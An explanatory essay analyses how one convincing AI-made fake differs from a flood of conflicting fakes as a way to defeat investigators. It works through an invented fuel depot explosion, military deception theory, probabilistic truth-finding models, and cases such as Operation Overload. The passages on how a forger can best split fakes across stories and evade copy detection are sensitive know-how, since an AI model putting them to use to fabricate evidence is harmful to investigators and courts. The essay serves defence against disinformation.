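# Flooding investigators with conflicting synthetic accounts of one event

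## What is the difference between one convincing fake and many conflicting ones?

Someone who wants to hide what happened can plant one fake good enough to pass as genuine, to lead others to a wrong conclusion. Or they can release dozens that contradict one another, so that the true record becomes one version among many, to stop others reaching any conclusion. People have long forged letters, staged photographs and coached witnesses. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound and video from a written request, has added an inexpensive new way to fabricate evidence. Whichever method is used, the facts must be established by police officers, judges, jurors and open-source investigators, who work from publicly available material such as social media posts, satellite images and records. Some of them now use AI systems for part of the reading.

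An invented case helps to compare the two methods. At 9.40 one evening, a fuel depot on the edge of a town explodes, killing four night workers. The only genuine footage is a neighbour's phone video, shot from her kitchen window, which shows smoke rising from the pump house for forty seconds before the blast. The depot's manager knew that the pump was overheating but kept it running, and he wants to hide this.

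An account of an event is any item that describes or depicts what happened, such as the neighbour's video, a witness statement, a photograph, a sound recording or a document. A synthetic account is one that somebody fabricated, in whole or in part, with generative AI. The manager might commission just one, a clip that appears to come from a security camera across the road and shows a small drone crossing the fence and hitting a tank. If the clip is good enough for investigators to take it as genuine, it is a single convincing fake. It offers sabotage as the explanation and gives them a reason to interpret the smoke in the neighbour's video as exhaust from a lorry.

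He might also fabricate more evidence of the drone, such as a clip from the next street, a photograph of a broken rotor in the grass, and a voice message in which a guard describes the whine of its motors. These are coordinated fakes, many fabricated accounts that all tell the same false story. They look like corroboration, which is support for an account from evidence that does not depend on it. But two accounts are independent only when neither copies the other and they have no common author, and the manager made all of these.

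Instead of promoting one story, the manager can publish sixty synthetic accounts in one night. In some, a drone strikes. In others, a tanker hits a wall, a worker lights a cigarette, lightning strikes, or masked men run from the gate. Several are copies of the neighbour's video, altered so that the smoke comes from a different building. This is a conflicting flood, meaning many fabricated accounts of one event that cannot all be true. The manager needs the neighbour's video to look like another fake, whether or not anyone believes any particular account.

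### Misleading a target and confusing one

Military planners had to choose between one convincing fake and many conflicting ones long before computers could generate images. In an essay in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig, then at the US Naval Postgraduate School, divided deceptions into two kinds by their effect on the target, the enemy whose decisions the deceiver hopes to influence. They drew mainly on cases from the Second World War.

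Misleading deception, which they also call M-type, lowers the target's uncertainty by building up one wrong answer until it looks right, so that the target commits everything to it. Their strongest example is the German attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941. Germany could not hide its troops on the border, so it passed them off as part of an exercise for invading Britain, and it encouraged Stalin's belief that an ultimatum would come before any attack. They quote Barton Whaley, an early student of deception, who wrote that this belief made Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong."

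By contrast, ambiguity-increasing deception, or A-type, leaves the target unsure which of several possibilities to prepare for. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies staged threats against Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean under Plan Bodyguard. The Germans found some of the threats more plausible than others, but they still held forces in Norway and the Balkans that they needed in France. A confused target may wait for better information, which gives the deceiver time, or spread its resources thinly to cover every possibility. The deception works only if the lies are plausible enough, and matter enough to the target, that ignoring them would be reckless.

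Under this scheme, the manager's drone clip and the coordinated fakes that back it up are misleading deceptions, while the flood of conflicting accounts is an ambiguity-increasing deception. Wartime deceivers would have told him not to rely on the clip alone. An Allied deception planner reported in 1944 that an enemy reacts to information from one source only if at least one other source confirms it.

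One kind can turn into the other. Daniel and Herbig thought the change usually runs from misleading to confusing, when the target resists the false answer or puts off choosing. They placed outcomes on a scale from utter confusion to convinced misdirection. Even Fortitude South, the plan to make the Germans expect the main landing at Calais, got only about three quarters of the way to misdirection by the eve of D-Day, since German troops still covered the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg. The same change could happen to the depot manager's fake if one analyst notices that the drone's shadow falls the wrong way and a colleague thinks the camera angle explains it. The manager would no longer get his finding of sabotage, but he would still benefit from the dispute about whether there was a drone at all.

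The two authors thought that strategic deceivers mostly aim to mislead rather than confuse, because misleading offers the greatest benefit. Such deceivers rarely succeed completely, since prudent commanders prepare for more than one possibility. This ranking does not fully apply to the depot. A general must position the divisions before the attack, however unsure the staff are, but an investigator works after the event and can wait or report that the cause is unknown. That freedom gives some protection against error, but it also suits the manager, because either a finding of sabotage or an open verdict would keep him out of court. A finding of sabotage would close the case in his favour, while an open verdict would leave him exposed if somebody reopened it.

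The U.S. Army's *FM 3-13.4* (2019), a field manual on deception, makes the same division and holds that confusion tends to work on indecisive decision makers who avoid risk, while misleading deception tends to work on strong-minded ones who accept it. Misleading deception is also harder to plan, because it requires detailed knowledge of how the enemy gathers and handles information. In the depot case, a criminal court is a very cautious decision maker, because it must acquit unless it is sure. The drone clip fails if the police hold footage from a camera the manager never knew about, but sixty conflicting stories can still confuse investigators after any one of them is disproved.

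All of this is based on case histories and practitioners' judgment. Daniel and Herbig conceded that historians can seldom determine how much a deception influenced a decision, because the deceiver usually builds on doubts or expectations the target already has.

### Four kinds of harm

"Harm" covers several different outcomes here, and an attack that is good at producing one may be poor at producing another.

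The most obvious harm from fake accounts is a wrong finding. For example, investigators might wrongly conclude that a drone destroyed a depot, and the police might arrest somebody for it. A single convincing fake is meant to cause this kind of error, as are coordinated fakes. A flood of conflicting fakes is badly suited to it because the accounts support different conclusions.

Conflicting fakes can prevent a court from finding what happened without making any false story probable, as long as they keep the true one below the standard of proof. That standard is how sure the court must be before it finds a fact, such as "more likely than not" or "beyond reasonable doubt". The philosophical paper *Real Fakes* (2022) distinguishes the ways fakes promote false beliefs and suppress true ones from a less obvious effect, in which they undermine the warrant for a belief, roughly the grounds that make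 a true belief count as knowledge. An investigator whose belief has lost its warrant may be right about what happened but cannot responsibly publish it.

A late finding can be correct and still arrive after the witnesses have scattered, the company has rebuilt the pump house or the public has lost interest. Fakes can cause this delay without anyone believing them, because the target of a plausible lie has to spend time on it even while suspecting it. Daniel and Herbig counted that time as a gain for the deceiver.

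The last harm is that investigators throw out genuine evidence, in this case the neighbour's video. This often leads to one of the other three harms, because without the video nothing contradicts the drone or settles the flood. It still needs counting separately, since investigators can discard a true record and reach the right answer by other means, or keep it and get the answer wrong. Daniel and Herbig cite a survey of ten intelligence "windfalls", cases in which valuable secrets seemed to fall into an enemy's hands. Five were genuine and five were plants. The recipients accepted every plant and dismissed four of the five genuine ones as too good to be true. The U.S. Army manual describes a German aircraft that came down in Belgium early in the war carrying real plans for the attack on Holland and Belgium, which the Belgian authorities took for a trick. Unlike the genuine documents, the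 plants had been made to be believable. Ten cases are very few, and the recipients were intelligence services that expected tricks, but the pattern suggests that suspicion alone is a poor defence.

A guilty party can exploit this kind of error without fabricating much. *Deep Fakes* (2019), by the American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, uses the term "liar's dividend" for what a guilty party gains when others can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. It describes two ways to gain this advantage. The manager can circulate an altered video that appears to contradict the accusation, which is risky if anyone capable of exposing it is looking. Or he can simply claim that the neighbour's video is fake. That denial becomes more believable as people learn how good fakes have become, so every successful campaign to warn the public increases the liar's dividend. A flood of conflicting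 fakes would also increase it, because each exposed fake about the depot gives people another reason to doubt the next video of the depot.

People do dismiss real media as fake. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study of Twitter posts about the war in Ukraine, in which the most common misinformation about deepfakes (AI-made videos of real people) was labelling real media as deepfakes.

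### Investigators and the watching public

Those Twitter users were members of the public, with no duty to establish what happened. A flood may affect them much more than it affects trained investigators, or much less. Sam Dubberley, who leads technology investigations at Human Rights Watch, describes such a difference in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026), a set of interviews about the war in Iran. He says the fakes slow his team down without changing how it investigates, but lead people at large to "question everything." In the terms used above, his investigators' findings come late, while the public throws out genuine evidence. This is one experienced person's impression, but it shows why a single figure for the damage a flood does would mean little.

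Most research measures effects on the public. *What do we study when we study misinformation?* (2023), a review of 759 studies in which researchers showed people false information, found that 78 per cent measured whether participants believed it and under 2 per cent measured their behaviour afterwards. Participants usually read a sentence or two of text and answered questions immediately. Fewer than half of the studies also showed participants true information, so the rest could not detect whether people rejected it. Evidence on deepfakes is more limited. Ching and colleagues found 22 relevant studies, many of which did not compare deepfakes with another kind of falsehood, and could not conclude that deepfakes are unusually persuasive.

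An investigator at the depot can spend weeks on an account, compare it with others and telephone the neighbour, so a fake that fools a hurried reader may be exposed within a morning. That suggests these studies overstate the danger of a single fake. But they didn't ask participants to reach a finding, so they can't measure whether one comes late or never comes. The review also left out experiments on simulated crimes and eyewitness memory, which are closer to a juror's task. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for investigators, identifies verification as the stage that matters most for reliability and the one researchers have explored least. Only one paper in its collection directly measured how often such a tool makes things up.

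The two audiences are still connected. Jurors come from the public, and a neighbour whom many people in town call a forger may decide not to testify.

### What generative AI changes

Image generators have mostly changed the cost, speed and variety of fakes, and each form of attack gains from this differently. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the generators available in October 2026. Users can now edit a picture through conversation, fixing visible flaws one at a time without changing the rest, which suits someone making a single convincing fake. Some systems also search the web as they work, so a picture of an invented incident can include a real street sign.

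Making coordinated fakes used to be laborious because the same guard and the same drone had to look alike in every picture. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images and, according to Google, keeps five characters consistent across its output. Wu and colleagues therefore treat agreement between pictures that may share reference images as weak corroboration. They rely on vendors' own documents for what these tools can do, and they don't estimate how often people misuse them.

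A flood of conflicting fakes needs volume rather than the polish and consistency that a single convincing fake requires, and falling prices matter most for volume. Several companies sell fast, cheap versions of their generators for bulk use, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloadable model with no fee per image and no company moderating the requests. To confuse investigators, though, the fakes must still add ambiguity. Sixty crude pictures that an analyst can reject at a glance add little, so whoever runs the operation must make them good enough that the analyst has to look twice.

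Hiding the truth behind contradictory stories predates AI. Plan Bodyguard did it with imaginary invasions, and Christopher Paul, a researcher at the think tank RAND, used the term "chaff cloud" in RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016) for the rival explanations that Russian propagandists put out after the downing of flight MH17 over Ukraine. By Paul's account, they were partly testing which rumours would gain traction. The depot manager can do the same with his sixty stories. If people repeat the drone story, he can drop the lightning and cigarette stories and spend the following week making the drone story more convincing.

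## What does probability say about many false accounts that disagree?

Investigators at the depot who cannot tell genuine accounts from fabricated ones can still count them. Computer scientists have developed a way to do this for choosing which value to keep when several databases disagree about the same fact. If the manager makes forty fakes, the simplest version of their method implies that the fakes could have almost no effect or hide the truth completely, depending on how he divides them among stories. That result depends on several assumptions, some of which a forger can violate.

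### Counting the reports

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, assume that exactly one of K possible stories is true and that all K are equally probable before any reports. Each source gives the true story with probability p and otherwise picks one of the other K − 1 stories at random, so each source gives any particular false story with probability (1 − p)/(K − 1). In the basic model, no source copies from another.

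Now compare two stories, a and b. If a is true, each report of a had probability p and each report of b had probability (1 − p)/(K − 1). If b is true, the two figures change places. Reports of any third story are equally probable in both cases, so they drop out of the comparison, which leaves:

odds of a over b = [p(K − 1)/(1 − p)] ^ (reports of a − reports of b)

The expression in square brackets is a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the evidence is one report of a story, and the claim is that this story is true rather than a particular rival. The ratio is above 1 whenever p is above 1/K, so a source can be wrong most of the time and still be useful. Suppose there are 21 stories and each source is right one time in six. If its errors are spread evenly over the twenty false stories, it gives any particular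 false story in one report out of 24. A report is therefore four times as probable if its story is true than if a given rival is true.

The depot example can illustrate this if it has eight genuine reports instead of one, say the neighbour's video and seven witness statements that describe smoke from the pump house. If the manager adds forty fakes, one item in six is genuine, which matches p. The depot figures are all illustrative, and a real investigator would not know p.

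| How the manager divides forty fakes | Probability of the true story | Probability of each false story he supports |
|---|---|---|
| 20 stories, 2 fakes each | 99.5% | 0.02% |
| 10 stories, 4 fakes each | 96.2% | 0.4% |
| 8 stories, 5 fakes each | 88.9% | 1.4% |
| 5 stories, 8 fakes each | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 4 stories, 10 fakes each | 1.5% | 24.6% |
| 1 story, 40 fakes | almost 0% | almost 100% |

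In the top row, the true story has six more reports than each rival. The odds against each rival are 4 to the sixth power, or 4,096 to 1, and even twenty such rivals together barely lower the probability that the true story is right. In the bottom row, the drone story has 32 more reports than the true one, and the odds against the truth are about 18 billion billion to one. With five false stories of eight reports each, the true story ties with all of them, and counting reports cannot separate them.

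On this model, the manager's fakes would be more effective if they agreed. Eleven fakes showing a drone would outweigh the eight genuine reports by 64 to 1. Agreement works better even if he only wants to create doubt. Six fakes that all show a drone lower the probability of the true account to about 94 per cent, while six that tell different stories leave it above 99.9 per cent.

### The jury theorem for many options

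The French mathematician Condorcet reached a similar result in the eighteenth century. He showed that if jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is also more likely to be right than wrong, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended this from two options to any number, where the option with the most votes wins. They proved that the correct option is the most likely to win as long as each voter is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong one. If there are k options and voters' errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, each voter needs only a better than 1/k chance of being right, which is the same threshold as in the counting model.

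The theorem describes votes before anyone casts them, while the counting model starts from the reports that have come in. The theorem is still useful because it shows that when sources are only slightly better than chance, adding more of them improves accuracy very slowly. List and Goodin calculated that if each voter has a 40 per cent chance of choosing the correct option and 35 and 25 per cent chances of choosing two wrong ones, the correct option wins outright in 41 per cent of votes among 11 people and 96.5 per cent among 1,001. If the chances are 34, 33 and 33 per cent, it wins less than half the time even with 1,001 voters. An investigator with a few dozen items therefore needs sources that do clearly better than chance.

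The proof applies to whichever option voters favour, correct or not. If five of every six items about the depot show a drone, an investigator who gathers more items from the same pool will become surer that there was a drone. List and Goodin assume that each voter decides independently, but the manager alone decided what all forty fakes would show.

### When the sources share an author

In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann imagine three witnesses to a murder. One reports a butler's jacket, another a kitchen knife, and the third an affair between the butler and the victim's wife. The pieces fit together, and that should raise our confidence in the story. But it should hardly do so if the witnesses agreed beforehand on what to say, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the rest.

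Their model gives each witness a hit rate, the chance of reporting something when it is true, and a false-alarm rate, the chance of reporting it when it is false. Suppose depot witnesses are twice as likely to report smoke from the pump house if it was there as if it was not, and the pump story starts with a probability of one in 21. Three independent witnesses who agree on the story raise its probability to about 29 per cent, and eight raise it to about 93 per cent. If the two rates are equal, any number of agreeing reports leaves the probability at one in 21. The rates are equal for a forger's accounts because what he fabricates does not depend on what happened.

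So if the investigators learn that one person made all forty drone clips, they should count the clips as one report at most. The true account, which had almost no chance before, then leads the drone account by seven reports, at odds of 16,384 to 1.

Dong and colleagues look for copying in the errors that sources share. Careful sources often agree on the truth because there is only one right answer, but two independent sources rarely make the same mistake. In their example, five databases list the employers of five researchers. Two of the databases have copied from a third, and a majority vote gives the wrong employer for three of the researchers. The copying shows in the false entries that the three databases share. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) gives an example about state capitals in which one shared error is about 49 times as probable if one source copied from the other as if the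 two were independent.

The manager therefore has to choose between fakes that agree, which gain weight in the count but show signs of a common author, and fakes that disagree, which hide the author but lose most of that weight. The method has less data at the depot than in a database because it compares sources over many facts, and each clip tells one story. Investigators would have to compare details within the clips. The method also assumes that copying between one pair of sources is independent of copying between any other pair, which is false if one man made all the clips.

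Bovens and Hartmann point out that a consistent liar can be as useful as an honest witness, provided we know that he lies. If the investigators could trace every fake to the manager and knew that he never told the truth, they could rule out each story he faked. He can prevent this by also fabricating a few clumsy versions of the true story.

Inventing more false stories can also make agreement between independent sources stronger evidence. The abstract of Bovens and Hartmann's book chapter *Testimony* (2003) describes "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which an unlikely report from several independent witnesses can earn more confidence than a likelier one would. The counting model reproduces this effect. If there are 21 possible stories, two independent reports of the same story, from sources that are right one time in six, raise its probability to 44 per cent. If there are 101, the story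 starts out much less probable but ends at 80 per cent, because two wrong sources are less likely to choose the same false story.

### Unequal sources and incomplete lists

The formula above gives every source the same accuracy, but the fuller version in Dong and colleagues' work weights each source by its record. In one of their examples, three databases name three different employers for the same researcher, so counting sources can't settle which is right. Their weights give a probability of about 90 per cent to the employer named by the most accurate database. A police camera at the depot that is right 97 per cent of the time would count as much as between four and five of the ordinary reports. But people can misjudge these weights. Investigators who mistake a polished drone clip for footage from such a camera would give it the camera's weight.

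Equal starting probabilities are also a simplification, since pumps overheat more often than saboteurs attack fuel depots. If the drone starts out a hundred times less probable than the pump, the manager needs four extra fake drone accounts to make up the difference, because each one multiplies the odds by four. Starting probabilities therefore give some protection against an absurd story, but very little if the story is plausible.

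Honest witnesses do not scatter their errors evenly either. Several neighbours might all mistake the same lorry for the source of the smoke, and the formula would then give their shared mistake too much weight. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) compares such methods, including one that estimates from the data how common each false answer is and another that discounts votes a source has probably copied.

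The hardest failure to notice is a list of stories that leaves out the true one. The model assumes that one of the K stories happened, so if the neighbour never posts her video and nobody else mentions the pump, all the probability goes to the false stories, and nothing in the calculation shows that a story is missing. The list can also gain false stories, since people may start to give lightning some weight merely because somebody has named it.

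### One genuine report

At the depot, the only genuine item is the neighbour's video, so no other genuine account can support it. The manager might respond with twenty fakes, each as convincing as the video and each telling a different story. If we ignore stories that nobody has reported, all 21 accounts are equally likely, and the true one has a probability of 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent.

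Or he might make one drone clip that is twenty times as convincing as the video, meaning its likelihood ratio is twenty times as large. The truth again has one chance in 21, but the drone account now has all the rest, a little over 95 per cent.

The truth is equally improbable in both cases, but a court would react differently because it looks for a story that meets the standard of proof. "More likely than not" means above 50 per cent. "Beyond reasonable doubt" has no agreed figure, but this example uses 95 per cent. The drone clip meets both standards, so the court makes a wrong finding. None of the 21 equally probable stories comes near either standard, so the court makes no finding.

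How much flooding the manager needs also depends on the standard of proof. In the earlier example of forty fakes spread over eight stories, the true account had a probability of 88.9 per cent. A civil court would still find that the pump caused the explosion and make the manager pay compensation, but a criminal court that required 95 per cent would acquit him.

This assumes that the court has to choose one complete story, but courts often ask a broader question. Of the twenty fakes in the level case, fourteen might blame someone outside the company, with some describing drones and others bombs or masked men. Each has less than a 5 per cent chance of being true, but together they give "an outsider did it" 14 chances in 21, about 67 per cent. Fakes can contradict one another on every detail and still agree on the one point their author cares about. The counting model doesn't capture this because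 it treats any two stories as completely different unless they match exactly. TruthFinder, one of the methods in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, lets similar answers support one another, which would help the manager here.

### Suspicion of every video

So far p has stayed fixed as the number of fakes increased. An investigator who sees sixty contradictory accounts of one explosion would lower p, and rightly, since at most one of sixty incompatible accounts can be true. The contradictions are evidence that most of the accounts are false, and a single drone clip provides no such evidence.

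This caution also weakens the genuine items. In the best case for the truth, with eight genuine reports against two fakes on each of twenty stories, the truth had a probability of 99.5 per cent. If the investigators come to think that each source is right only one time in eleven, each report multiplies the odds of its story by two instead of four, and the same 48 items leave the truth at 76 per cent. At one time in 21 the multiplier is 1, so counting reports doesn't help them, and the truth falls back to its starting value of 4.8 per cent. The manager could cause this much distrust through the liar's dividend alone, without adding any fakes.

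The philosopher Don Fallis described this kind of loss for video in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). He used Brian Skyrms's theory of signals, in which a signal carries the information that something is true if the signal is more probable when it is true than when it is false. The amount of information depends on the ratio of those two probabilities, which is the likelihood ratio. Fallis compared deepfakes to harmless snakes with the colours of a venomous species. As the mimics spread, a predator learns less from the colours, even though the venomous snakes have not changed. In the same way, convincing fakes make a video of an event more probable when the event never happened, so genuine videos carry less information too.

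Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a video of smoke at the depot's pump house would turn up if the pump had failed, and a 0.3 per cent chance if it had not. The neighbour's video then has a likelihood ratio of 100 and raises the probability of the pump story from one in 21 to 83 per cent. If cheap generators raise the 0.3 per cent chance to 10 per cent, the ratio falls to 3 and the probability rises only to 13 per cent, even though nobody has tampered with the neighbour's phone.

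According to *Real Fakes*, this can happen even if no fakes exist, because it depends on how probable convincing fakes on the same subject are. By that reasoning, the neighbour's video loses some value as soon as people learn that the manager has a motive and a generator. An analyst who can reliably spot the manager's fakes avoids most of this loss, because how much information a signal carries depends on who is reading it.

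### How much trust can recordings lose?

Fallis's critics accept that fakes lower the likelihood ratio but doubt that they lower it much. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022), a philosophical reply to Fallis, lists reasons why animal signals stay reliable despite mimics: senders and receivers may both gain from honest signals, faking may be difficult or expensive, and others may punish cheats. The paper argues that similar protections apply to photographs. However, its point about difficulty and expense relied on the skill and computing power that a good deepfake then needed, and cheap generators have since greatly reduced both requirements. Its point about common interest applies better to family albums and property listings than to a man facing prosecution.

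Two arguments in the paper remain useful here. First, receivers should keep responding to a signal, even if most examples are fake, when being fooled does little harm and missing a real one does a lot. Investigators are roughly in this position, since checking a fake may take an hour and throwing out the neighbour's video could lose the case. A juror who is fooled may convict an innocent person, and so has a reason to stop listening sooner. Second, a fake is useless to a mimic once nobody believes the real signal, so mimics need people to keep trusting it. This applies to the manager if he relies on one drone clip, but not if he releases a flood of fakes.

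The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023) gives another reason for calm in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*. When we trust a thermometer, we rely on the people who design, make and maintain it, even if we can't name them. Habgood-Coote argues that we trust recordings in the same way, through shared rules about how people film, edit and publish. Deceptive deepfakes break those rules, but so do misleading cuts and old footage with new captions, and we still learn from video. On this view, the loss of information that Fallis describes is "merely quantitative", a matter of degree.

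History partly supports Habgood-Coote. In 1871 the photographer Eugène Appert pasted the heads of Paris Communards onto the bodies of actors and sold the results as pictures of their crimes. American newspapers of the 1880s routinely altered photographs. People came to trust photographs later, largely because press photographers built a profession in which "faker" was an insult. If fakery on its own made recordings worthless, they would have been worthless for much of their history. Habgood-Coote's remark that most deepfakes look crude is now out of date, but the historical argument does not depend on it.

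A difference of degree can still decide a case, as the fall from 83 to 13 per cent did. The rules that protect a news agency's pictures don't cover a clip that a stranger posts from her kitchen window, because no editor can dismiss her for faking it. Her video gains similar protection when she gives her phone to the police and testifies under penalty of perjury that she filmed it.

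## How does a flood of fakes slow investigators down?

Calculating which of sixty accounts is true assumes that somebody has examined all sixty. At the depot, investigators would have to trace each clip, and the time they spend on a fake would delay their check of the neighbour's video. The length of the delay depends on how many items arrive, how long each takes to check and the order in which the team checks them.

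### The arithmetic of a backlog

Suppose four people each spend six hours a day checking items, and each item takes two hours. Together they clear 12 items a day. If 30 arrive every day, the backlog grows by 18 a day and reaches 90 after five days. A genuine item that joins the end of the queue then waits 7.5 days before anyone opens it, even if the flood stops that evening. At five minutes each, a forger would spend 12.5 hours making 150 fakes that take the team 300 hours to check.

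The team could first spend ten minutes on each item, checking whether it comes from a known campaign or repeats a file they already have. Thirty of these checks take five hours a day, which leaves time for nine or ten full checks. Whether this helps depends on how many items the team can discard at this stage.

| Approach | Backlog after five days | Wait for a new item |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything in order | 90 | 7.5 days |
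| Quick look, discard none of 30 | about 103 | 10.8 days |
| Quick look, discard 15 of 30 | about 28 | 2.9 days |
| Quick look, discard 21 of 30 | none | same day |

The quick look makes the wait longer unless the team can discard at least seven of every thirty items. Crude fakes therefore do little to slow a team that sorts first, but sorting wastes time when the flood consists of good fakes. Sorting can also lose genuine evidence. Some of the depot manager's sixty fakes are altered copies of the neighbour's video, and a hurried analyst could mistake the original for another copy and discard it.

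The team could also start with items from people who give their names. If the neighbour hands her phone to the police, they can examine it that day, however long the queue is, but a copy of her video that a stranger reposts without her name goes to the back. The team could instead check the newest items first. Each item would then have a 40 per cent chance of being checked on the day it arrives, but the team may never reach those it misses that day.

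All these figures are calculated as if the items were unrelated, but the ones from the depot all show the same fence and tanks at about the same minute. Checking the neighbour's video and each of the sixty fakes from scratch would take the team 122 hours, or just over five days. If twelve of the fakes show lightning, a single weather record could rule out all twelve and save the team about a day. A flood of fakes about one event therefore takes less time to check per item than a flood about many.

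A single hard fake takes less time than either. Suppose the drone clip is so good that one analyst needs two weeks, or 60 hours, to expose it. That is a fifth of the time the 150 ordinary fakes would take, and the other three people can carry on working. But the analyst will spend that long on it only if something looks wrong. If the clip passes the ordinary two-hour check, the team loses almost no time but reaches a wrong finding.

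### Operation Overload

A pro-Russian campaign has been trying to fill fact-checkers' queues since at least August 2023. The activist group Antibot4Navalny and the French news agency AFP exposed part of it in January 2024 under the name Matryoshka. Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues (2024), in *Operation Overload*, uncovered much more of it for CheckFirst, a Finnish software company, and Reset Tech, a non-profit that tracks disinformation.

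The operators first post a fake on Russian-language Telegram channels and then on websites friendly to the Kremlin. Next, accounts on X point news organisations to it and ask them to verify it. Finally, the operators email newsrooms with links to the earlier posts, so that the fake seems to have spread by itself. The fakes include videos with the stolen logos of Western broadcasters, screenshots of invented articles, and photographs of graffiti that probably never existed. The senders pose as concerned citizens and use subject lines such as "Please check". They write from Monday to Friday and took the Ascension Day weekend off.

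The researchers collected 221 emails from 20 organisations, most of which had received identical messages. When a journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV replied to one sender with an assessment of the claims, the sender asked whether as many people as possible could see the journalist's work. The researchers concluded that the operators welcome publicity, even from a debunking. Fact-checkers therefore lose time checking a fake and may also help the people who sent it by publishing the result.

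For about 50 of the fakes, the researchers found 250 articles by fact-checkers and news outlets, an average of about five per fake, though some stories drew dozens. The researchers did not measure how long the articles took. If each took two hours, the total was 500 hours, when checking each fake once would have taken about 100. That overstates the waste somewhat, since some of the articles only reported other people's checks.

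The campaign then grew. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* update (2024) reports about 71,000 emails to nearly 250 organisations between January and September 2024. *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* (Gilbert, 2025) reports that the operators sent up to 170,000 emails to more than 240 recipients from September 2024 to May 2025. That is roughly 700 emails per recipient, or about four every working day. At two hours an email, they would take up a third of the four-person team's time.

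Much of this load was repetition. In the same eight months the campaign produced 587 different pieces of content, or three to four per working day across all recipients. At two hours per item, checking them would have taken about 280,000 hours if each of the 240 organisations had checked all 587 alone, but about 1,200 if they had divided the items among themselves.

Generative AI helps explain the campaign's growth. Gilbert reports that the campaign made 230 items between July 2023 and June 2024, or about 19 a month, and then about 73 a month in the later period, mostly with AI tools. The number of videos rose from 150 to 367. The operators used publicly available image and voice generators, including the image generator Flux, from the German company Black Forest Labs. In one video, they cloned the voice of Isabelle Bourdon, a lecturer at the University of Montpellier, so that she appeared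 to urge Germans to riot. The footage came from a university video in which she discussed a science prize. CheckFirst's third *Operation Overload* report found that the campaign had used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions.

The operation was still running in 2026. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Smirnova and Meyer, 2026), a study by the German research organisation CeMAS, documented 141 different videos about German elections between 30 June and 28 August and attributed them to the campaign with high probability. The videos falsely accused 53 politicians of murder, corruption, fraud or addiction, among other things.

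### Why some fact-checkers stopped feeling overloaded

Fact-checkers in Southeast Europe have found the campaign much easier to handle than its size suggests. In *Operation Overload in SEE*, an article by the regional fact-checking network SEE Check, Jordi Ilić of the Croatian outlet Faktograf recalls taking the first few emails for legitimate inquiries before noticing the suspicious attachments and Telegram links. Vesna Radojević of the Serbian outlet Raskrikavanje says the messages always came in English, with photographs attached and many links and words such as "scandal" and "shock" in the text. Fact-checkers warned one another, sent examples to CheckFirst and trained younger colleagues, and once they knew the pattern, they could recognise the emails at a glance and ignore them.

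This matches the last row of the table, in which a team that can discard most of what arrives has no backlog. The evidence is testimony from a few people in three countries, and nobody timed their work before and after the emails began. Darvin Murić of Raskrinkavanje in Montenegro said the emails wasted minutes the newsroom could have used better but never disrupted its work as a whole. Ilić pointed out that other newsrooms may not recognise the messages. Radojević thought the habit of treating them as harmless was dangerous, because one of the links could eventually carry spyware.

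The campaign has also struggled to reach the public. *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, examined posts from the second quarter of 2025. X had removed 73 per cent of the sampled posts, up from 20 per cent in the previous quarter, and TikTok and Bluesky had removed more than 90 per cent. Bots seemed to account for most of the likes and reposts that remained. Removing posts doesn't stop the emails, though, so these figures are weak evidence of how much time fact-checkers lose.

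Overload also differs from the depot case in an important way, because its fakes don't contradict one another much. They cover the war in Ukraine, the Paris Olympics, American politics and many other subjects, and even when several concern one topic, they push the same message. Three videos with the logo of *The Times of Israel*, for example, accused Ukrainian scammers of taking $30 million, $1.8 million and $2 million from people in Israel. The campaign is good evidence that a determined sender can take up investigators' time and that shared records can save much of it. It does not show what happens when investigators must choose between the fakes to reach a finding.

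### The Iran war of 2026

The war that the US and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 produced fakes about many events at once. Five days in, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, wrote that the war "might have already broken the record" for viral AI fakes in a conflict. *AI on the frontlines*, a European Broadcasting Union review, quotes him alongside checks by several public broadcasters.

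*What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) reports that AFP had published more than 500 debunkings by 1 April, a rate it had never seen in a crisis. Between a fifth and a quarter of them involved AI, so AI had added to the older work of debunking falsehoods spread without it, not replaced that work.

Brookings (2026) used Community Notes, the system through which volunteers on X add context to posts, as a broader measure. More than 5,000 notes had mentioned AI since the war began. In the two months before the analysis, such notes made up 7 to 8 per cent of the total, compared with 1.5 per cent around the US election of 2024. These figures include an unknown number of notes that wrongly called genuine posts fake. The share of notes that other users rated helpful fell as the share about AI rose. X cannot control how many volunteers turn up in a crisis, whereas a company with its own checkers can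 reassign them.

Corrections often came too late to matter much. Chopra reports that an AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa collapsing had ten million views and no Community Note after 20 hours. When a note appeared a few hours later, the video had more than twelve million views. Real videos of smoke near the tower were circulating at the same time.

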